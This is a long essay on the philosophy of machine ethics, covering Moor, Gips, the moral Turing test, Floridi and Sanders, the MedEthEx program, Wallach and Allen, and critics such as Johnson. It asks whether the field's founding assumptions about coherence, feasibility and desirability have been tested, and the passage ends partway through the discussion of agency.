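# Has machine ethics been critically examined, or only refined?

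## What machine ethics is, and how to tell examination from refinement

Machine ethics is the research programme that studies how to give machines the ability to make moral decisions. Most of its researchers are philosophers or computer scientists. They hope to build machines that make moral decisions without direct human input, usually called artificial moral agents (AMAs). Authors differ on what they mean by "agent". Some mean only that the machine behaves in ways sensitive to moral considerations, whatever its inner life, which the literature calls functional morality. Others mean something closer to the sense in which a person is a moral agent.

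Machine ethics took shape as a research programme around 2005. It assumes that the idea of a moral machine makes sense, that someone could build one, and that someone should. Without a clear idea of what counts as examination and what counts as refinement, it is hard to tell whether researchers have ever tested those assumptions in ways that could show them to be wrong, or have mostly improved the methods that depend on them.

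Machine ethics concerns machines that operate without a person steering them and have to work out for themselves what they may do. In *Machine Ethics* (2011), a collection they edited, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson use two vacuum cleaners to distinguish it from the ethics of using computers, which is easy to confuse with it. A person steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner, while a Roomba moves around the room on its own. The steered machine is a tool that the person is responsible for using properly, so the ethics involved is ordinary human ethics applied to a new object.

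A single device can raise both sorts of problem. The Andersons describe a demonstration video of a simple household robot that gives reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medication and to show it the empty pillbox, then lectures her on how important the medicine is, while a relative watches over the internet. The relative has to decide whether they should be watching, but machine ethicists would like the robot itself to be able to answer questions such as how hard to press a competent adult who may not want to be pressed.

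In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a joint paper by machine ethicists and commentators, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) treat machine ethics and the ethics of human conduct as branches of AI ethics and call the second by far the larger.

### From a magazine article to a field

The phrase "machine ethics" is older than the field. In *A Question of Responsibility*, an article for *AI Magazine*, Waldrop (1987) argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, and that perhaps people needed a theory and practice of machine ethics. He opened with Isaac Asimov, who had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers and gave his own robots three built-in laws: never harm a human or allow one to come to harm, obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and protect yourself unless that breaks either of the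 others.

Eighteen years later, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) devoted a symposium to machine ethics. It was one of eight held in Arlington, Virginia, on 4–6 November 2005, and the two Andersons and Chris Armen co-chaired it. In the abstract on AAAI's site, the organisers wrote that in all past research on technology and ethics "only human beings have engaged in ethical reasoning", and that the time had come to add an ethical dimension to at least some machines. Poulsen and colleagues date the philosophical foundations of the field to this symposium.

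The technical report from AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers. One concerns a "Utilibot", a mobile robot based on utilitarianism. Another is titled *Machine Ethics and Human Ethics: A Critical View*, so the field had at least one self-described critic at the start.

A special issue of the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed in 2006, and in 2011 Cambridge University Press published the Andersons' collection. In one of its five parts, Drew McDermott, Steve Torrance, Deborah Johnson and others raise difficulties for the project. The Andersons introduce that part as a set of issues that researchers will need to resolve for the field to progress. This framing is generous to critics, but it presents every objection as a problem to solve and leaves little room for one that might be a reason to abandon the project.

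Poulsen and colleagues credit the term for these machines, "artificial moral agent," to a 2009 book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, but Allen and two co-authors had already used it in the title of a 2000 paper.

### Agents, patients and Moor's four kinds

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong and who, on most accounts, can be held responsible for them. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count when they decide what to do. A healthy adult is both, and a hammer is neither. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, since we have duties to it but don't blame it for what it does.

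Both questions arise for machines. A 2012 symposium called *The Machine Question* considered what moral claims a machine might have on us and whether it could bear responsibility, and the Andersons gave a keynote talk in the same conference track. Machine ethics is mainly about agency, but agency and moral standing are harder to separate than they seem. One reason, given in Susan Leigh Anderson's contribution to the 2011 volume, is that a machine that uses moral principles to guide its own behaviour has to determine whether to count itself among those affected. A program that only advises people on how to treat other people doesn't, which is part of why she would start with advisers.

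The most widely used scale of moral machines comes from the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor. In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, Moor (2006) started from the complaint that nobody can say whether machine ethics exists until people agree on what it is. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) set out four kinds of ethical agent with everyday examples.

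- **Ethical impact agents** have good or bad effects, intended or not. A computerised watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks the balance, hands over the right amount and often caps what a customer can withdraw in a day. It never considers why.
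- **Explicit ethical agents** can identify ethical information in a range of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had no real example and used Asimov's fictional robots. A domestic version would be the medication robot if it could weigh the woman's health against her right to be left alone, and settle the matter differently on different days.
- **Full ethical agents** make ethical judgements too, but they also have consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about things) and free will. The example is any normal adult human.

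The scale grades machines by how ethics gets into them, not by whether they behave ethically. Moor, for example, calls a home computer an implicit *unethical* agent if a virus has made it send spam. He also concedes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and Anderson and Anderson report the view that a neural network trained to behave ethically falls in a grey area between the two.

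Moor recommends explicit agents as the programme's target because full agents are too ambitious a goal, at least for now, and implicit agents are too modest. Much of the later argument depends on this choice. It lets a researcher claim that a machine does ethics while leaving open whether the machine could ever be conscious or free. A critic who thinks nothing can do ethics without those features will see the choice as avoiding the difficulty.

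Designers can build an explicit agent in two main ways. In top-down design, the programmer gives the machine principles to apply to cases. A top-down medication robot might follow a simple utilitarian rule. For each possible action, it would estimate how much pleasure or distress each person would feel, for how long and how probably, multiply the three, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples, such as several hundred cases in which experienced nurses decided whether to insist or let the matter drop. The top-down robot can show its reasons, but its decisions are only as good as the principle it was given. Learning from examples avoids the need for an agreed principle, but the robot also learns the nurses' mistakes and may be unable to explain its decisions. Some designs combine the two approaches. Susan Leigh Anderson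 proposes starting with a list of duties, any of which a weightier one can override, and letting the machine learn from particular cases which duty should take priority when they conflict.

### A test for examination

The founding assumptions of machine ethics correspond to three questions. The coherence question is whether it makes sense to call a machine a moral agent. The feasibility question is whether a programmer can capture moral judgement in a program, or a program can learn it. The desirability question is whether anyone should build machines that make moral decisions.

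Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Moor imagines a robot perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, and remarks that she would probably, and justifiably, still want to choose for herself. In this example, leaving the decision to a robot is feasible but not desirable. The roboticist Alan Winfield, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, takes a similar view of machine ethics as a whole. He wants to find out whether moral behaviour can in principle be modelled on a computer, but remains sceptical that putting such machines into the world would be wise.

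Work counts as examination if it could lead to the answer "no" to one of the three questions, and as refinement if it assumes the answer is yes and improves the theory, the technique or the test. Two invented papers illustrate the difference. Both use the same robot and the same nurses, to make the two kinds of work harder to tell apart.

In the first, a team trains the medication robot on 500 cases that nurses have judged. Its verdicts match the nurses' 84 per cent of the time, and a better learning method raises the figure to 91. This may be excellent work, but it is refinement, because no result could have counted against the programme. If the figure had dropped to 70, the team would have concluded that the new method was worse, and nobody would have concluded that machines cannot learn moral judgement.

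In the second paper, researchers give the same 500 cases to two separate panels of nurses. They announce beforehand that if the panels agree little more often than chance would predict, they will conclude that there is no stable moral judgement here for a machine to learn. They then report what they find. This is an examination of the feasibility question in one area of medicine, because the result could have counted against the programme. It would still be an examination if the panels agreed almost perfectly and the result strengthened the programme.

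An angry paper can still be refinement, because neither topic nor tone decides the classification. In 2005, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard published an angry protest, *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, after the symposium rejected his paper and offered him a poster instead. He complained that every paper about implementation used logic, except one by Marcello Guarini that used neural networks, and that the organisers had ignored reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward. He had a grievance, so his description of the papers may not be fully reliable. But even if he was right in every detail, his protest was refinement, because both sides agreed on building moral machines and disagreed about how to do it.

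Each of the three questions also has to be followed through three stages: whether anyone raised it, whether members of the programme answered it, and whether the answer changed what they build or claim. The programme's uptake of a criticism is what its members do in response. Suppose the panels in the second paper disagree badly. Members might ignore the finding, or reply in print that nurses are the wrong judges and carry on as before. Or they might restrict the robot to cases on which nurses do agree, or turn it into an adviser that leaves the decision to a person. Only these last two responses reach the third stage, because they change what the programme builds.

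The first stage is easily met, since the field's founding meeting included a paper called *A Critical View* and its main anthology has a whole part for objectors. The second and third are more informative but must be interpreted carefully. A lack of response may only mean that an objection was weak. A builder who narrows a claim may be responding to critics, or may have run out of money or found the engineering too hard. The best evidence of uptake is a change that its author attributes to the criticism, but such evidence is scarcer.

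### Why an untested core may be no fault

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) gave a strong reason to hesitate before concluding that researchers did something wrong by never testing their assumptions. He analysed science in terms of research programmes, which are sequences of theories that share a "hard core" of a few central claims. Members of a programme agree not to give up these claims. When trouble arises, they adjust or replace the auxiliary hypotheses around the core, which Lakatos called the "protective belt".

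Suppose the core and the auxiliary hypotheses together imply that we will observe something, and we do not. Then at least one of them is false. We cannot tell which by logic alone, and Lakatos's rule is to attribute the failure to the belt of auxiliary hypotheses rather than to the core.

History supports Lakatos here, even if his view sounds like an excuse for stubbornness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), one of his key examples was Mercury, whose orbit shifts around the Sun in a way that Newton's laws do not predict unless some other large body is pulling on it. Astronomers could find no such body, but they kept Newton's theory for decades until Einstein offered something better, and Lakatos thought they were right to. Copernicus's theory also seemed to fail a test. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift against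 the more distant ones over the year. The shift is so small that no instrument could detect it until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus, so astronomers who rejected his theory at the first failed observation would have rejected a true one.

On this view, members of a healthy programme spend most of their time on refinement. If machine ethicists have rarely asked whether ethics is the sort of thing a machine can do, that alone does not show that they have done anything wrong. Anderson and Anderson summarise Susan Leigh Anderson as saying that "the belief (or hope) that ethics can be made computable" is central to the project, which is something very like a hard core. Poulsen and colleagues, by contrast, report that machine ethicists argue about most aspects of moral machines and agree only that the research is useful and worthwhile.

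Lakatos did think that programmes could go bad. He called a programme progressive if each new theory in it predicts unexpected facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true. A programme is degenerating if the changes only patch over failures after the event and lead to nothing new. The builders of the medication robot, for example, might respond to every failure by removing the awkward cases from its remit, or by loosening what they mean by "moral" until the robot qualifies. They would keep their core but learn nothing. If they instead changed the robot's principles, and it then gave sound verdicts on kinds of case that nobody had used to design it, the same core would look promising, though still untested. Even a verdict of degeneration is provisional, since a programme can recover.

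The scheme fits some questions in machine ethics better than others. It fits feasibility best, because builders can make predictions and see them fail. Coherence depends partly on what we mean by "moral agent", which experiments alone can't settle. The scheme fits desirability worst. Astronomers harmed nobody by waiting for better telescopes, but a hospital that installs moral machines before anyone has properly asked whether it should puts its patients at risk. Lakatos's patience with an untested core is therefore much easier to extend to the claim that moral machines are possible than to the claim that we ought to have them.

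## What the founders argued and what they set aside

Gips (1991), a computer scientist at Boston College, raised all three questions about moral machines at a workshop in Florida fourteen years before the AAAI symposium, though he gave desirability little more than a remark in brackets. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, he asked what the top-level instructions of a free-ranging robot should look like. He dismissed Asimov's three laws as "laws for slaves". He wanted robots that behave like ethical people, so he went through philosophers' theories of how people ought to behave to see which ones a programmer could use.

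A robot that judges actions by their consequences would need four things: a way to describe the situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each would lead to, and a way to score the result. Gips granted that the prediction would be extremely hard to program, but he located the ethics in the scoring. He wrote the score as

∑ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or goodness that person *i* would get and wᵢ is how much that person counts. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else something positive. A utilitarian counts everyone equally, and someone worried about justice might give more weight to the badly off.

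The weights alone can decide what the robot does. Suppose the medication robot could press a reluctant woman to take her pill, which would be worth −2 to her and +3 to her anxious daughter, or leave her alone, which would be worth +1 to her and −1 to the daughter. With equal weights, pressing scores 1 and leaving her alone scores 0, so the robot presses. If the programmer instead counts the woman double because she is the worse off, pressing scores −1 and leaving her alone scores +1, so the robot leaves her alone.

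Gips saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" here, because nobody knows how to measure happiness so that we can add one person's to another's. He was more hopeful about systems of rules, such as the ten proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert (don't kill, don't deceive, keep your promise and so on). But rules conflict, and Gert allows exceptions when an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing them. Gips found this reasonable but hard to implement. He also noticed that Aristotle's view that people acquire virtue by practice fits well with neural networks, which learn from training.

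He discussed coherence by comparing the question of whether a robot that behaves ethically would really *be* ethical with John Searle's question of whether a computer that can hold a conversation in Chinese really understands Chinese, and he left both open. On desirability, he imagined a government or a rich philanthropist releasing thousands of saintly robots to help people, wondered in brackets whether we would like the consequences, and suggested that such a robot might serve best as an adviser.

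His positive case was that people would learn from trying to program ethics. He quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth's view that nobody really understands a thing until they can express it as an algorithm, and he expected the attempt to expose gaps in ethical theories. This is a good reason to try, but it holds even if the attempt fails, since a theory that nobody manages to program also teaches us something. So a programme justified this way can run for a long time without anyone having to ask whether it should stop.

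### The moral Turing test

Colin Allen came to machine ethics from the philosophy of science and mind, and had mostly worked on animal cognition. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he recalled that his first step was to recruit an ethicist, Gary Varner, as a co-author. Allen initially treated feasibility as an open question, starting with what he called technical questions, such as whether anyone could compute Kant's or Bentham's theory.

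*Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, which Allen and Varner published with Jason Zinser in 2000, starts with two obstacles to building such an agent. People disagree about which moral standards are right and about what it takes to be a moral agent at all. Philosophers might never settle either question, so Allen, Varner and Zinser looked for a test that would let builders proceed anyway.

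The founders borrowed a criterion for moral agency from Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality. If interrogators cannot identify the machine more often than chance would allow, it counts as a moral agent by this criterion.

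Allen and his co-authors saw that this test depends heavily on talk. A machine might explain its reasons well but behave badly, and a decent person may be bad at explaining why they did the right thing. So they considered a second version, in which the judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine have done, with any clues to identity removed. But a machine that returned every lost wallet would fail this version, because the judge could tell that it behaved better than people do.

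To fix this, Allen and his co-authors proposed a comparative version, in which the judge reads the pair of descriptions and says which agent behaved less morally. The machine passes if judges do not choose it significantly more often than the person. The machine that returns the wallet does well on this test. But the test only requires a machine to match ordinary human conduct, which is often poor, and a machine could pass on average despite occasionally doing something appalling. They admitted both problems, and thought builders should aim for a machine that deserves moral praise.

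A machine can fail this test, so the test is more demanding than most of what the founders proposed. But it addresses whether machine morality is feasible, not whether the idea is coherent. Someone who thinks a moral agent must be conscious will not change their mind because a judge failed to spot the machine, just as Turing did not persuade Searle. The paper postpones that argument so that the work can proceed. Wallach and Allen returned to the test in their 2009 book, as *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* records. It still has supporters, including Bohn, who defended it in *The Moral Turing Test* and again in 2025.

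### Floridi and Sanders: agency without a mind

Allen and his co-authors bypassed the dispute about what a moral agent is, but two Oxford researchers, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, tried to settle it. Their paper *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) concluded that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. No other founding text argues so directly that the idea of a machine as a moral agent is coherent, and the argument depends on the order of its steps.

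Floridi and Sanders began with what they called the level of abstraction. In their example, three people are discussing a car. One wants to buy it and looks at how many owners it has had, another tinkers with engines and looks at the engine and the paint, and the third cares about running costs and resale value. The set of features each person tracks, with the values each feature can take, is a level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders held that for some concepts, including "agent", we can't sensibly say whether a thing qualifies until someone specifies which features to consider. They denied that this makes the answer arbitrary, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others.

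They then gave three criteria that an agent has to meet at the chosen level.

- **Interactivity:** the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the agent can change its own state without a direct prompt from outside.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

The criteria are meant to exclude things like earthquakes, which affect the world but which nobody wants to call agents. Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses, illustrates how the criteria and the levels work together. It has a box for each of about 300 board positions, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads for the losing moves. After a draw or a win, the operator adds more beads of the colours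 played, and in time Menace stops losing.

Someone who watches a single game sees Menace interact and make its own moves but cannot see it learn, so at that level it is not adaptive. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it meets all three criteria and is an agent. Someone who opens the boxes and reads the instructions sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so Menace is no longer adaptive or an agent at that level. Floridi and Sanders accepted this result and thought the tournament view was the right one for most modern software, since its users cannot inspect the code.

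Floridi and Sanders then added one condition for *moral* agents, that they can do things that cause moral good or evil. They imagined two agents, H and W, looking after patients in a hospital. Both respond to a patient's condition, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures from experience. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is a human and the other is a program, and an observer at this level of abstraction cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders argued that if the human counts as a moral agent on this evidence, so does the program.

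Such an agent is good or evil depending on whether it stays within a threshold. For an email filter, the observer might track the percentage of messages that the filter puts in the wrong place, and people agree in advance on a limit, called the tolerance, of perhaps 2 per cent. If *f* is the function that turns the observed features into a number and τ is the tolerance, the agent is morally good as long as *f* ≤ τ and evil if *f* exceeds τ. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, *f* could be the difference between how well they are and how well they ought to be. The function can be entirely mathematical, but people still have to use moral judgement to choose τ.

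Floridi and Sanders considered four objections: that a program lacks goals, mental states, freedom or responsibility. They replied that designers can easily give a program goals, so goals do not separate people from machines. They argued that mental states cannot be seen from outside and matter only when we ask about blame. The kind of program they had in mind could have acted differently, and they thought this was all the freedom it needed. They took the objection about responsibility much more seriously, and conceded that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame software.

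They answered by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is also responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it has the right intentions. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child is accountable for a good outcome but not responsible for it, because the dog was playing a game. Oedipus tried hard to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, so he was accountable for doing both but not responsible.

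The distinction is meant to help when software does harm and there may be no individual to blame, because large teams write software out of other people's components and some of it changes as it runs. On this view, we can still identify the program as the source of the harm and deal with it by monitoring and modifying it, cutting it off from other systems, or deleting it.

A critic can reply that responsibility is part of what "moral agent" means, so Floridi and Sanders are using the phrase to mean something else. But even if they are completely right, they have shown only that it is coherent to call a machine a source of good and evil. An email filter that stays within its tolerance is a morally good agent by their definition, though it does no moral reasoning, and on Moor's scale it would be an implicit agent at most. Machine ethics hoped to build machines that make moral decisions, and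 the claim that this is possible needs a separate argument.

Their definition also makes it almost trivial to show that such agents are feasible, since email filters already existed and meet it. They did not ask whether anyone should hand moral decisions to such systems, and did not need to, because an agent can meet their definition without making any.

### Moor and the Andersons: doing ethics without being a person

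Moor asserted the coherence of moral machines more than he argued for it. He called it "a coherent possibility" that robots will one day make good ethical decisions, at least in limited situations, and act on the basis of their ethical understanding. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he described the question of whether robots could ever be full ethical agents as a wonderful topic, but wrote that "the issue need not be settled for robot ethics to progress".

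Moor was more cautious about feasibility. In 2006 he argued that the work would be hard because there was no agreed ethical theory to program, the learning methods of the time were limited, and computers lacked the common sense to recognise harm. He still favoured going ahead because machines were becoming more powerful and more independent, which gave people a growing interest in machines that treat them well.

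Anderson and Anderson, who did more than anyone to organise the field, made a similar argument. In 2007 they began with the ethical ramifications of what machines already do and will do, and warned of serious repercussions if researchers neglect them. They pointed to South Korea, which had enlisted more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010. In *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, they used the example of a robot assistant in a care home to show that moral quandaries arise for robots in ordinary situations, even if machines never rebel.

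The Andersons' premise that what robots do can help or harm people is hard to dispute, but it doesn't by itself show that robots should reason about ethics. Designers can keep a care-home robot's ethical effects under control by limiting it to fetching things slowly and calling a nurse, without teaching it any ethics. The Andersons also need to show that safe design will not be enough because designers cannot foresee every situation in which a robot will have to choose, which may well be true of some robots.

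In *Towards Moral Machines*, a published discussion, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) described the project's original purpose as providing evidence for three claims: that even systems that are not fully developed can do things of ethical concern, that ethics is "representable and computable", and that ethical principles can guide what an autonomous system does. The last two concern feasibility. To their credit, the Andersons treated them as claims that needed evidence, and offered a working program as that evidence.

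### MedEthEx, the worked example

MedEthEx, short for "medical ethics expert", is a program that advises on one common dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, the health care worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. Trying again may upset the patient and fail to respect their choice, but accepting the refusal may lead to harm if the patient refused because they were frightened or misinformed.

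The Andersons took their duties from three of the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work in medical ethics: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and beneficence (doing good). Following the philosopher W. D. Ross, they treated each as a *prima facie* duty, one that a weightier duty can override. Beauchamp and Childress offer no rule for deciding which duty is weightier, so the program had to supply one.

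The program represents a case by scoring each duty from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction, with 0 for neither. The Andersons gave it several cases in which they thought the right choice between accepting the refusal and challenging it was clear. It then used inductive logic, a method for finding general rules that fit particular examples, to produce a principle from these cases. Under this principle, the worker should challenge the decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either *any* violation of nonmaleficence or a *severe* violation of beneficence.

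If A, N and B are the scores that accepting the refusal gets for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence, we can write the rule roughly as follows:

challenge if A < 2 and (N < 0 or B = −2)

The cases below are invented to show how it works, and the scores are illustrative.

| The patient refuses | A | N | B | What the rule advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dialysis, after long thought and knowing he will die without it | +2 | −2 | −2 | Accept |
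| an antibiotic for a dangerous infection, because of a false rumour | +1 | −2 | −2 | Challenge |
| physiotherapy, in a bad mood, and would miss some benefit | +1 | 0 | −1 | Accept |
| a change of dressing, out of fear, and would suffer mild harm | +1 | −1 | 0 | Challenge |

Accepting the refusal has equally terrible results in the first two cases, and the rule treats them differently only because the man who refuses dialysis knows what he is choosing. In the last two, a small violation of the duty to avoid harm leads to a challenge, but an equally small violation of the duty to do good does not. Susan Leigh Anderson was pleased by this asymmetry because Ross had also held that the duty not to harm weighs more. She also thought it supported John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which we draw principles from our judgements about cases, test them on further cases and adjust until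 principles and judgements agree.

The Andersons' program was a real but easy test of feasibility. It could have found no rule that fitted the verdicts, or an absurd one, but it found one that many doctors would accept. However, the Andersons had chosen this type of dilemma because, as Susan Anderson said, the ethics in it is clear, and they trained the program on cases with clear answers. The result shows that a program can find a pattern in judgements that experts already share, but leaves open what happens when they disagree.

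Much of the ethical judgement also happens before the program starts, when someone assigns the numbers. Two nurses might accept the same rule and still disagree about a patient, because one thinks fear has clouded his judgement (+1) and the other thinks he has understood everything and is frightened anyway (+2). In the dressing case, that one-point difference decides whether the worker should challenge him. MedEthEx provides no way to decide which nurse is right, and this may be the hardest part of the decision at the bedside.

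### Wallach and Allen's two axes

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen classified systems like MedEthEx by their autonomy and their sensitivity to moral considerations. Autonomy is how far a machine acts without a person directing it. Sensitivity is how far it can detect moral considerations and adjust what it does in response. A machine can be high on one and low on the other. An autopilot, for example, flies a plane by itself but is sensitive to almost nothing of moral importance, while MedEthEx responds to three moral duties but can only give advice.

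What they called operational morality is near the bottom of both axes. For example, a gun with a childproof safety catch has some ethics built into it, but its designers did all of the moral thinking. Full moral agency, the kind we attribute to trustworthy people, is at the top of both. Functional morality covers the large area in between, where a machine has some ability of its own to respond to moral features of a situation.

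The argument based on the map is that engineers are already moving machines along the axis of autonomy, for commercial and military reasons, and that a machine that acts more and more by itself without becoming more sensitive to moral considerations is dangerous. So researchers should work on sensitivity, and they can begin without settling whether a machine could ever be a full moral agent. Allen kept to this view after the book came out. In the National Humanities Center's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), he contrasted the growing number of machines that operate under little human oversight with the still remote prospect of machines that can follow moral principles, let alone understand them.

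If the first premise is right, the argument is strong for people who cannot slow the machines down, but weaker for people who can. The trend is not irresistible for a hospital manager, for example, who can decide not to buy an autonomous medication robot. Wallach and Allen knew that the premise was open to question. Before turning to methods, they gave one chapter to whether humanity wants computers making moral decisions and another to whether robots can really be moral. Still, most of the book concerns methods, including the top-down approach, which grew out of Allen's early question about computing the ethics of Kant and Bentham.

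### Room for objectors in 2011

The Andersons' 2011 collection is good evidence against the charge that the founders hid from criticism. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents*, Deborah Johnson answers no to the coherence question, and Floridi argues for the opposite answer in the same part of the book. Editors who wanted to protect an assumption would hardly have printed the two so close together.

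Susan Leigh Anderson also wrote a chapter, *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, that takes up the worries that ethics cannot be computed, that machines cannot behave ethically because they lack free will, consciousness and emotions, and that, as relativists hold, there are no correct answers to program. These are objections to the whole enterprise, and she did not present them as anything narrower.

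Her reply on free will and consciousness drew on another of her chapters, *Machine Metaethics*, where she argued that a machine can do the right thing and justify it by an acceptable principle without being responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders similarly separated the source of an action from whoever deserves the blame, but she also required the machine to be able to give the justification, which would exclude an email filter. She replied to the relativist that ethicists agree about many cases, and that machines could keep to those.

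Her answers are reasonable but short. The chapter is six pages long, while the Andersons' chapter on how a machine can learn duties and principles from ethicists is seventeen. Page counts are weak evidence, since a good answer can be brief, but the difference suggests where the two editors thought work remained to be done.

### What the Andersons later changed

Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos interviewed the Andersons in 2021, when the two had had some seventeen years to reconsider, and pressed them on most of the founding assumptions. Susan Leigh Anderson still believed that ethics is computable in principle, but she would not say the same of all thought and gave artistic ideas as a possible exception. Both Andersons wanted machines that behave better than people do, so they saw little point in copying human judgement with its prejudices.

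Some exchanges in Anderson and colleagues come close to critical examination. Gounaris and Kosteletos asked whether a machine caught between two duties might calculate for ever. Michael Anderson replied that if the duties are so evenly balanced, the machine can choose either when time runs out. They also asked whether a finite set of principles could enable a machine to recognise every situation that calls for moral thought. Susan Leigh Anderson answered that it would not need to, because everything a robot does around people, however trivial, is morally better or worse, so it should apply its principle to all its actions. She added that such machines would work in particular domains, each with a limited number of duties.

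A robot that applies its principle to every action avoids the problem of recognising moral situations, but it still has to recognise moral features, such as the fact that the woman who refuses her pill is crying. Michael Anderson granted the general point, saying that machines with finite abilities will make mistakes, as people do, and will have to learn from them.

In the 2011 volume, Susan Leigh Anderson thought that a machine guided by moral principles must determine whether to count itself among those affected. Ten years later she seems to have changed her mind, saying that a machine need not determine its own status to decide how to treat others. Michael Anderson explained that a robot has a duty to maintain itself only so that it can keep serving its user. Neither credited the change to a critic.

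They were also doubtful about deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, which uses many-layered neural networks to find patterns in large amounts of data. Michael Anderson said that there was too little ethical data for it to help much, and that nobody could guarantee how a system would behave without being able to inspect it. His point about data has held up less well than his point about guarantees, because chatbots trained on enormous quantities of text have since begun answering moral questions for the general public.

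The clearest revision concerned life-and-death decisions. Susan Leigh Anderson said that, until recently, the two of them had held that machines should not make such decisions autonomously, because even ethicists disagree about them. This limited the programme and followed from their premise that machines should keep to cases on which experts agree. She now made an exception for driverless cars. She argued that everyone agrees we should cause the least harm, and that roads with only driverless cars would cause less harm than roads full of tired and distracted human drivers. After discussions with the researcher Edmond Awad, she had also come to accept that the public should have a say in what the cars do when someone is likely to die.

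This is a kind of uptake, since she named the person who persuaded her to give the public a role and described what had changed, but it made the programme less restrictive. She then argued that the new position was consistent with the old one, because people write the rules that the cars follow, and so still make the decisions and can be held accountable for them. If that is right, the car is applying a decision that somebody else has made, and it looks much more like Moor's cash machine than like the explicit moral reasoner that she and her husband set out to build.

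## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

The Andersons and Moor wanted builders to proceed before anyone had settled whether a machine could be a moral agent in the full sense. Several philosophers have argued that it can't. If they are right, "artificial moral agent" is at best a loose name for a useful device and at worst misleads people about who is responsible when the device does harm.

Most of these critics start from what philosophers call the standard account of agency. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), explains it with simple cases. Trees grow leaves, but growing leaves is not an act. Dogs and people perform acts, so both are agents, but only people can deliberate about reasons. On this account, a *moral* agent must also be able to choose freely and know right from wrong. The critics' main opponents are functionalists, who think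 that moral agency depends on what a thing does and how its internal states work together, not on what it is made of or whether it has feelings.

### Intentions and freedom

Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006), an objection that the Andersons reprinted in their 2011 collection, takes five conditions for action from contemporary philosophy. The agent must have mental states such as beliefs and desires, including an intention to act. It must do something outwardly, its mental states must cause what it does, its behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. Johnson thought computers plausibly meet every condition except the one about mental states. For example, when a program sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, something inside the computer has caused an outward event that harms a patient.

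Johnson illustrates the missing condition with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. They think she is about to do something terrible and want to stop her, and each has a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack doesn't. She says the difference is that John formed an intention to act and Jack did not, and that this was an exercise of their freedom.

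1. A moral agent's behaviour comes from its mental states, and one of these is an intention to act.
2. Intentions to act arise from the agent's freedom.
3. Computers have no mental states, and even if we described their internal states as mental, none of them would be an intention that arose from freedom.
4. So no computer is, by itself, a moral agent.

Johnson anticipated the objection that neural networks have a kind of freedom too, because their own programmers often can't predict their behaviour. She answered that we can't know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally, and she admitted that human freedom is itself mysterious. But then we also can't know that the networks' freedom differs from ours in that way. Her answer supports the claim that nobody has shown computers to be moral agents, which is much weaker than her conclusion that they can never be.

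The best reply is that having an intention requires less than Johnson supposed. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argued that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. It must be significantly independent of its programmers and operators, behave in a way that we can explain only by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm, and show that it understands a responsibility to others. Suppose the medication robot returns three times in an afternoon, tries a gentler approach each time, and calls the woman's daughter only when the woman's breathing gets worse. If we can explain this only by saying that the robot is trying to protect the woman while respecting her wishes, on Sullins's view it has that intention.

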